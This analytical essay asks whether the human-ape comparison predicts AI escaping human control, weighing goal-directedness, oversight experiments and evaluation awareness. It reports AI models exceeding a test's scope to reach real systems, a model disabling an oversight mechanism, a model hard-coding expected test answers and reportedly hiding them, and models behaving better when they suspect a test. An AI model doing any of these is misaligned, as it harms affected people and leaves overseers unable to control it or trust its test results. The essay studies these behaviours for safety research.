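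Archaeologists can compare the complexity of tools with brain size. Ben-Dor and Barkai report that brains began to grow about two million years ago, but that the number of steps in making a stone tool hardly rose until about 600,000 years ago. This suggests that bigger brains didn't quickly lead to more complex tools. The greatest distance over which people moved stone grew about a hundredfold, to several hundred kilometres by the height of the last ice age. If tools became more complex wherever groups of people with same-sized brains had more contact, that would be evidence for the role of cooperation and culture. The role of language is harder to test because speech leaves no fossils.

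Individual intelligence, culture and cooperation evolved together in humans, but AI developers can test their effects separately. They could give one very capable model and a group of a thousand weaker ones the same total computing power and the same problems, and run the experiment twice. The weaker models could exchange messages and keep notes from one problem to the next only in the first run. If the single model did better in both runs, individual intelligence would look more important. If the weaker models did better only when they could share what they had learned, culture and cooperation would look more important.

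The problems should include ones that matter for control, such as gaining access to a simulated company's computers, because a result about mathematics might not apply to them. If sharing turned out to matter most, tests of one model at a time would underestimate what a large group could do, and overseers would need to watch what the agents write to one another.

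## Whether the comparison assumes agents with goals of their own

Knowledge and cooperation gave humans the means to control other species, but humans also wanted things that those species had. Every animal in the comparison wants things, because natural selection removed creatures that didn't look for food or avoid death. These drives are enough to explain why a farmer and a gorilla come into conflict when they need the same forest. Critics say that people who call AI a "species" assume, without argument, that it would have the same drives and the rivalry that follows from them.

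This objection applies to the third of AI Impacts' four steps, that AI will essentially be a species. A system could be better than people at everything that matters for control and still not be a rival. In the chapter on goals in *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo raises the possibility of AI systems that follow instructions very well without having goals, much as a calculator does sums without wanting to. He also explains why people readily expect a capable AI to have goals. They save money because it will be useful later, so they easily imagine a cleverer being doing the same thing better. But evolution also gave people short-term drives, including one for power itself, so it is hard to tell how much of human ambition comes from reasoning about distant aims.

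He points out that humans took over the world without anyone planning centuries ahead. Many individuals each made a slightly better tool or explored slightly further. AI systems might not need a grand plan to displace people either, but something would have to keep them expanding their influence, as everyday wants kept humans expanding theirs.

People could also lose oversight of a system that has no goals. Ngo's example is a program that trades shares very well without understanding how this affects society. If enough companies relied on it, people might be unable to correct it and too dependent on it to stop it. But such a program wouldn't hide its mistakes or work around a repair. Bostrom's answer about the off switch, that humans are an intelligent adversary, applies only to a system that is trying to achieve something.

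### What coherence theorems leave open

According to one well-known argument, a sufficiently intelligent system must have goals. Suppose a traveller prefers Paris to Rome, Rome to Vienna and Vienna to Paris, and will pay €10 to exchange a ticket for one they prefer. The traveller starts with a ticket to Paris, pays to exchange it for Vienna, then Rome, then Paris again, and ends up with the same ticket and €30 less. Losses like this are the basis for coherence arguments that rational choices must be consistent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

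People presumably couldn't catch a superintelligence making inconsistent choices, so it would look to them like a maximiser. That sounds dangerous, because staying switched on and gaining resources would help with almost any goal.

Rohin Shah accepts that a superintelligence would look like a maximiser but denies that it must therefore have goals. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he shows that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the next action. Then define

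*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a function gives a robot one point for each step in which it twitches. A robot that only twitches scores 10 out of 10 over ten steps, which makes it a perfect maximiser of that function. So we can't tell from the fact that something is a maximiser whether it will twitch or take over the world.

Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain an excellent model of the world and of how to change it without ever using that knowledge to choose an action. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but says this is a fact about what people build and doesn't follow from intelligence alone. The comparison with apes can't show whether intelligence can exist without goals, because the two always occur together in animals, where a brain that did nothing for its owner's survival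 or reproduction would have wasted energy.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts disagreed with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argued that these arguments give some reason to expect goals, because a system that notices its inconsistent choices leave it worse off has a reason to change them. But in her 2022 list of counterarguments for AI Impacts, she says that nobody knows how strong this pressure is or where it leads. For example, a system might rank apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular.

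### Grace's weak agents and short-term goals

Grace also questions how goal-directed a system would have to be before it was dangerous. She imagines a range of thermostats. A simple one switches the heating on and off, and a better one also opens windows. The most extreme one upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. That one is dangerous, but a system could be useful while being far less goal-directed. For example, a household robot could follow a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would tidy the house reliably but wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so or try to make itself more consistent.

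Grace doubts that buyers would pay for the most goal-directed systems. She argues that if a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong goal causes a disaster, a weaker one should cause smaller accidents, which customers would notice. Employers similarly tend to prefer staff who follow rules over staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She concedes that the market would still produce more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer.

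An agent's reason to seize resources also depends on how far ahead its goals extend. Someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't leave the board to raise money for better chess training. An AI whose goals end with its current task likewise has little reason to seize resources. People seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so they may not pay for AI systems that do.

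Grace also asks how far a trained system's goals would be from human ones. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving one thing out of a description of human values could ruin the future. If the description left out boredom, for example, the best future it allowed might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose is ruined too, yet image generators trained on many photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Their errors are much smaller, and an AI that learned human values as well as these programs learned faces might be close enough. She accepts one serious exception, a system with quite different goals that pretends to share ours until it is free to act.

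For each gap, she described what the world might look like if that gap mattered. In one scenario, which hasn't happened, customers mostly want systems that turn text into pictures or more text, and companies easily avoid making agents. In another, AI systems run businesses and direct traffic without any apparent wish to reorganise the universe. That is much closer to the world in 2026, but people who fear superintelligence could expect weaker systems to behave this way too.

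### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that even people who avoid openly human language about AI often make assumptions that come from biology. They expect an advanced AI to exist continuously as an individual, learn from its own experience, modify itself and pursue goals in the wider world. He contrasts animals with engineered systems, which need none of this:

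| | Animals | Engineered AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A distinct organism | A system of components |
| How new ones appear | Birth and development | Someone downloads files |
| Basis for learning | Individual experience | Pooled training data |
| Measure of success | Reproduction | Fitness for a purpose |
| Continuous existence | Necessary | Optional |
| Acting on the wider world | Necessary | Optional |

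Drexler's alternative is a large collection of AI services, including some that develop new services, which together could do everything people want from a superintelligence. More knowledge makes a translation service better at translating, for example, but gives it nothing to pursue once it has finished. People could also have one service propose plans and another criticise them. If each service is a fixed function that can't negotiate or adapt, the two can't collude against their users.

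He doesn't claim this removes the danger. Someone could combine services into an agent, and competition between systems might produce one that nobody intended, as evolution once did. He also expects services to routinely interact in harmful ways, which would give people experience with such problems before they faced anything very powerful.

Some of his description fits the AI of 2026. Companies start copies of a model as needed and train their models on pooled data. But they haven't kept to narrow services. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that works on software, finance and science. In testing, the model took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer could check.

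### Why training and customers favour agents

Ngo agrees with Shah that intelligence doesn't automatically bring goals. He breaks goal-directedness into six traits, each a matter of degree:

- understanding that one is part of the world and affects it;
- considering long sequences of actions;
- choosing among them by their outcomes;
- caring about effects far away or far in the future;
- being united behind one plan;
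- and changing the plan when circumstances change.

A language model might answer questions that no human can and still have no goals of its own. It might even be easier to build a machine that does science than one with humanlike desires, since tasks that people find hard are often easy for AI, and vice versa.

He still expects many systems to acquire the traits because training will reward them. In a complicated, open-ended environment, an agent that thinks about the long-term effects of its actions will usually do better than one that doesn't. Flexible planning helps even more if the agent has to compete with others.

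No company can train a system through decades of real events, so very large goals would have to grow out of smaller ones. Ngo thinks they could, because humans evolved in small groups and some now try to influence the whole world for centuries. Humans are again the only precedent for this kind of growth. Also, people who want to change the world may be following a drive for status that evolution gave them directly, which an AI might not have.

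Customer demand is another reason to expect AI agents. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to giving information will be less intelligent and less valuable than ones that act. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar case. It quotes Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025, and adds that the longer a task is, the more initiative an AI needs to finish it.

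The market has favored AI agents, but it mainly rewards persistence on the customer's job. A company that wants software rewritten over a weekend needs an agent that keeps going when something breaks, but has no use for one that keeps pursuing goals after the job is done. Demand for agents is therefore better evidence that AI will have goals for the length of a task than that it will have lasting goals of its own, as a species does.

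### Made minds and evolved minds

AI developers design, train, test and select their systems, which apes never did with humans. Critics think this difference makes the analogy fail because it removes the cause of the conflict. Humans and gorillas compete because natural selection shaped each for its own survival and reproduction. Developers can reward a model for being helpful and discard it if it isn't, much as breeders did with golden retrievers.

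Defenders reply that developers have much less control than the word "design" suggests. *If Anyone Builds It* describes AIs as "grown, not crafted". Engineers choose how to score a model's behaviour, rather than writing goals into it, and an automatic process adjusts the model until its scores improve. The supplement gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model. When it had to write a program that passed certain tests, it occasionally cheated by writing one that just returned the expected answers. Some users said it hid these shortcuts in other files. Neither Anthropic nor its customers wanted this, but training had rewarded programs that passed the tests.

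Ngo distinguishes what a system has been selected to do well from what it is trying to achieve. Natural selection favoured humans who had many descendants, yet people use contraception. Unlike evolution, developers can choose their tests carefully, but they also judge a system by its behaviour, and systems with different goals may behave the same way in every test.

Testing has a statistical limit as well. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent trials, its developers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.03% of the time in situations like those. A billion uses could then include up to about 300,000 failures. The developers would learn even less from the trials about a situation they couldn't reproduce, such as a real chance for the model to escape their control.

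The difference in origin means that no one can infer an AI's goals from those of apes or humans, because developers are trying to produce something else. They may not succeed, but a failure in training might produce a system that flatters its users or stops work early, rather than a rival. Defenders of the comparison need a reason to expect large-scale goals that conflict with human ones, and the fact that training is imperfect isn't enough.

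### Unauthorised behaviour in 2025 and 2026

AI agents have provided some direct evidence about this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

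Four other incidents happened by accident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests, and the models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. These figures don't give a useful rate of misbehaviour, because in a great many of the transcripts the model had no way to reach the internet.

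A later model might misbehave less often in tests because it recognised them, rather than because its goals had improved. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

Anthropic's diagnosis mostly suggests that these incidents don't show the models had goals of their own, although this made little difference to the people affected. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task", which a person had assigned. The models persisted past a boundary, which is one part of goal-directedness, but the known facts can be explained without any aim that would have outlasted the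 test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It considers unknown, severe misalignment of the pervasive kind very unlikely. A lasting goal of the system's own would probably pervade its behaviour. But Anthropic became less confident overall. The *System Card* (September 2026) for its next models rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing the incidents.

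Many earlier experiments are weaker evidence, because the researchers supplied the goal. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, discuss one in which the instructions told a model to achieve its goal at all costs. The model then learned that its developers wanted something else, and sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that a model can disable oversight to pursue a goal it was given, but not that it would adopt the goal unprompted.

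Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange. Summerfield and his co-authors don't rule out that AI systems scheme, but they want researchers to test more mundane explanations, as Terrace eventually did with Nim, before crediting a model with intentions.

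### Field's survey of experts

AI experts disagree about whether advanced systems will have goals. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. He had emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at a large AI conference, and only about 10% replied.

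Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than a piece of software. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
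| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Safety researchers and academics differed by 0.36 points on whether such drives will emerge and by 1.64 on whether people can always turn AI off, so in this sample they disagreed more about oversight than about goals. However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers had also attended the same fellowship.

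Field found that people who knew less about AI safety research were less worried, and suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. The relationship was also weak. Familiarity with the idea that different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Reading a short article barely changed respondents' views.

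### Evidence of a stable, unintended goal

Shah's twitching robot shows that researchers can always invent a goal to fit what a system has already done. A goal is worth attributing to a system only if it predicts what the system will do next better than a simpler explanation does.

Suppose researchers gave a model hundreds of unrelated jobs, such as translating a contract or planning a delivery route, without mentioning any wider goal. Each job would include an unauthorised way to get more computing power, which would help in half the jobs and be useless in the rest. If the model took the extra power in 20% of the jobs where it helped and almost none of the others, it would be overstepping for the sake of its task. If it took the power in 20% of both groups, the needs of the task couldn't explain the overstepping.

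The behavior might still be a habit, perhaps because getting extra computing power had nearly always helped in training. Researchers could test this by blocking the usual way of getting it. A system that works by reflex, like Grace's household robot, would probably stop, while one that had computing power as a goal would look for another way to get it. The case for a goal would be stronger if the model accepted a lower score on its assigned task to get more computing power. It would be stronger still if the model kept doing so after further training meant to stop it. The incidents of 2026 can't settle the question this way, because in each of them the model had an assigned task that its actions might have served.

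A positive result would be more informative than a negative one, because a system that recognised the experiment could leave the computing power alone.

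## Whether a less capable overseer can check a more capable system

An AI system with harmful goals of its own could do little damage if its overseers recognised every bad plan in time to stop it. Apes can't protect themselves from humans this way. A gorilla that watches surveyors mark out a road can't work out that loggers will follow. If people understood a superintelligence's plans equally poorly, they could not oversee it. Several critics of the comparison think people would understand them better, because human understanding differs in kind from an ape's.

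### Goldfish, ants and universal understanding

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a post to an internet mailing list, Robin Hanson (1998) objected to the idea that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants. Neuroscience, computer science and other sciences of mind have produced many concepts that apply to people, animals and machines. Hanson thought people could use them to imagine a "zoo of possible minds", work out the advantages of each, and ask which ones somebody would want to build. If the ant comparison were right, none of these concepts could describe the minds that would soon matter most. He accepted that nobody can predict in detail how future minds would interact, but he saw this as the usual difficulty of predicting the future.

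Hanson's remark about goldfish, which Vinding quotes, relies on the same idea. He says that understanding another mind takes both abstract thought and knowledge about minds in general, and that people already have a good deal of that knowledge.

The writer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, tried the argument on an extreme case, a solar system turned into one computer. Naam says he could still calculate how much computing it could do before its star died. He could also predict that messages between several such computers would be slow, because nothing travels faster than light, and that programs inside them would probably compete for limited resources.

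Naam may be right about all of this, but the laws of physics rule out only plans that would violate them. That is little help to an overseer who has to approve or reject a particular plan.

Others go further and hold that abstract language is already universal, so no mind could have a more powerful kind of understanding. They draw this idea from the Church–Turing thesis in computing, according to which a very simple machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can imitate that simple machine, and so could in principle follow every step of a superintelligent program. On this view, a superintelligence would only have more speed and memory than people, so the gap would be unlike the one between people and chimpanzees, who lack a kind of understanding that people have.

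But a person can carry out steps without understanding them, as many children do with long division. It is also hard for people who use a language to tell whether it is universal. A notation for whole numbers seems complete to someone who only counts, yet it has no way to write a half. Defenders can fairly answer that people invented fractions and could extend their language again when they needed to, though inventing fractions took a long time.

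### Understanding in principle and checking in time

Hanson claimed that "given enough of us and enough time", people can understand nearly anything important, but overseers have limited time. If a computer does a trillion operations in one second, a person working through them at one per second, without sleeping, would need almost 32,000 years. Unlike a chimpanzee, the person could eventually follow the program, but neither could stop what it does next.

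AI systems can also produce work faster than people can read it, even if none of it is difficult. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies of one AI system did a million hours of work in 100 hours. If each hour of work took one minute to review, one full-time reviewer would need about eight years to check it all. Keeping pace would take nearly 170 reviewers working around the clock.

A company could do that for some projects, or have other AI systems do part of the reviewing. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that organisations able to oversee an activity may still skip the oversight to save time or money. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight an activity needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen or narrow this gap.

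A superintelligence could also explain its plans in terms people can follow, which no human can do for an ape. This helps only if the explanation is accurate, and an overseer who needs the explanation would have difficulty checking its accuracy.

For now, overseers can often read the reasoning a model writes out, but that record may be getting less complete. The UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing out its reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

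### When checking is easier than producing

An overseer can sometimes check an answer without following how someone reached it. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a couple of minutes by looking for repeated digits in any row, column or box.

The best example from 2026 is mathematics. AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and some of the proofs are in a form that a computer can check. Every line of such a proof must be an axiom, a definition or the result of applying one of a fixed list of rules to earlier lines. A fairly small program checks every line in the same way whether a student or a superintelligence wrote the proof, and rejects the whole proof if any line breaks the rules. This requires no insight into why the proof works, so people can trust a result that they could never have found and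 perhaps can't follow.

Putting mathematics into this form is also getting faster. Anthropic's model took 30 hours to do it for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Somebody still has to make sure that the checking program has no errors and that the formal statement means what people think it means. If one definition is slightly wrong, the program may approve a proof of the wrong statement. But these are much smaller jobs than finding the proof. Machine-checked proofs therefore show that a less capable party can sometimes check a more capable one.

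Most work that people would want from a superintelligence has no check this good:

| Task | What overseers can check | What they can't easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Every step, by computer | Whether the formal statement matches the intended one |
| Writing a large program | Whether it passes the tests they chose | What it does with inputs nobody tried |
| Designing a drug | Its structure and the results of short trials | Harm that appears after many years |
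| Advising on economic policy | The arithmetic and the statistics | Whether another policy would have worked better |
| Training the next AI system | Its scores on tests | Its behaviour in situations unlike the tests |

Checking is difficult partly because overseers usually want to know that something is absent. An overseer can check a Sudoku grid from the digits on the page, but to confirm that a plan is safe, they must establish that nothing it could lead to is seriously harmful. Even a small program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

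A proof can show that a program behaves correctly on every input, but only if people can state exactly what the program should do. Nobody knows how to write "this plan leaves people in control" precisely enough for a computer to check it. Overseers could refuse any plan that comes without a proof, but they would give up most of what a superintelligence could do for them.

### Experiments with weaker overseers

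Researchers can study the remaining tasks directly by having a weak overseer supervise a stronger AI system. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published an early experiment on this, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They had a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, label the answers to a set of tasks, and it made many mistakes. They then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, although it could have learned to copy the mistakes. With an added technique that encouraged it to keep its own answers when it was confident, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

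They measured success by how much of the gap in performance the student recovered:

(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − supervisor's score).

With invented scores of 60% for the supervisor, 75% for the student, and 90% for a student trained on correct labels, the result would be 0.5. The experiment was encouraging about training, but GPT-4 had no reason to mislead its supervisor. It had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about similar tasks, and human writing may not help a superintelligence as much on tasks that no human can do.

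*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which weak language models judged stronger ones. Oversight worked in some conditions but failed when the capability gap between the models became too large.

Another line of research uses debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument can recognise it once an opponent points it out. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a text they couldn't see. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for people. These judges mostly lacked information, though, whereas an overseer of superintelligence would also lack ability.

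*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested a gap in general ability instead. The judges were a range of AI models and people without expertise in the subject, and the debaters outperformed them on standard benchmarks. People corrected their judgments through debate but the weaker models didn't, even though the gap was largest for people and the open-source models. So the size of the benchmark gap can't be all that matters, and a weak AI model may be a poor stand-in for a human overseer.

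In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge had to decide whether a model's solutions to programming problems were correct. The judge heard either from that model alone or from a critic as well. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a stronger judge, the benefit was only 0.033, because that judge did much better without help. With the critic, both judges did about equally well. But the critic was as capable as the model it criticised, so overseers of a superintelligence would need an equally capable critic that was on their side.

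In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt to measure how the success of oversight depends on the gap in capability. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. They compared these ratings with a rating of general ability from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. If one model leads another by 400 points on Chatbot Arena, people are expected to prefer its answer about ten times in eleven.

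They also studied a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Here are their estimates for a total gap of 400 points:

| Game | Overseer's job | What greater general ability does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
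| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Helps both sides, the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | Helps the side that inserts the flaw more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an escape in a role-played story | Helps the overseer, not the AI trying to escape | 9.4% |

Even the debate figure is poor, since a judge who tossed a coin would get half of all single debates right.

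A chain of overseers, each checking a more capable system, helps only slightly in one of the paper's theoretical examples. The final system is 500 points more capable than the first overseer, and an overseer would succeed 76% of the time against an equally capable system. Checking the final system directly works 15% of the time. With two steps, each works 43% of the time, so both work 18% of the time. With three, each works 55% of the time, but all three must work, and the overall rate falls to 16%.

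These percentages don't estimate how often people would lose control. In the Backdoor Code games that the researchers ran, even the strongest models got a flaw past the weakest overseers no more than about half the time, so the 10.0% must come from extending the trend to stronger systems. The Wargames result depends on a language model that narrated the game and decided whether the AI had escaped. The differences between the games are more useful than the exact figures because they suggest that people could choose kinds of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system.

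### Models that consider whether they are in a test

All such experiments are more useful if a system behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, but that has become harder to assume. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网, in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

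A model can consider that question and then behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic's 43% figure for the same model is lower partly because it counts only transcripts in which awareness of a test affected a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

Two studies from November 2026 tried to measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, compared with 57% and 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The test used only one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

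Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned what the benchmark was for.

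Overseers learn very little from a model passing a test if it behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a safe system passes each test 99% of the time and an unsafe one passes 40% of the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes in a row multiply the odds that the system is safe by more than 8,000. If the unsafe system instead recognises 96% of the tests and passes all of those, its overall pass rate rises to 97.6%, and ten passes multiply the odds by only about 1.15. These pass rates are invented, and the 96% comes from a measure of something weaker than recognition, but the tests would lose much of their value as evidence even at a lower recognition rate.

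A failure is still more informative than a pass. With the same numbers, one failure multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 2.4. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) likewise advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. In the paper's experiments, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

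Developers can supplement tests by watching what models do in real use, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes. They then don't have to make a test look real, but by the time a superintelligence first fails in real use, it might be too late to correct the failure.

### How the experiments compare with the ape case

Despite their faults, these experiments are better evidence about oversight than the history of humans and apes. They involve AI systems that people trained and an overseer that is trying to do the job. Human evolution happened only once, but researchers can repeat these experiments, change the capability gap and give the overseer a critic. Engels and colleagues, for example, ran 50 wargames for each pair of models.

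An advantage of the ape comparison is its larger gap in ability, which the experiments can't yet match. Another limitation of the experiments is that researchers already know the right answers and can use them to score a weak judge. A superintelligence's overseers would often have nobody to tell them when they had made a mistake, so errors that are obvious in an experiment could go unnoticed for years.

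A trend across several measured capability gaps is better evidence about whether oversight will work across a larger gap than the single enormous gap between gorillas and humans, since gorillas never tried to oversee humans. The trend may change at larger gaps, and current results differ too much from game to game to support a confident extrapolation. Unlike further thought about gorillas, more experiments can reveal such a change.

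Comparisons between species would become redundant if researchers could use the capability gap between overseer and system to reliably predict how often oversight fails. To show this, they would have to publish predictions for each new generation of AI before testing it. The tests would need tasks that can't be checked automatically, overseers far less capable than the systems, and systems that can't tell the tests from real use.

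Suppose the predictions held for several generations of AI systems, and researchers understood why well enough to extend them to superintelligence. If failures stayed extremely rare however wide the capability gap became, what happened to the gorillas would be no reason to expect worse. If oversight nearly always failed beyond a certain gap, whatever people changed about the training or the overseers, that would be a much better reason for alarm than the comparison with gorillas.
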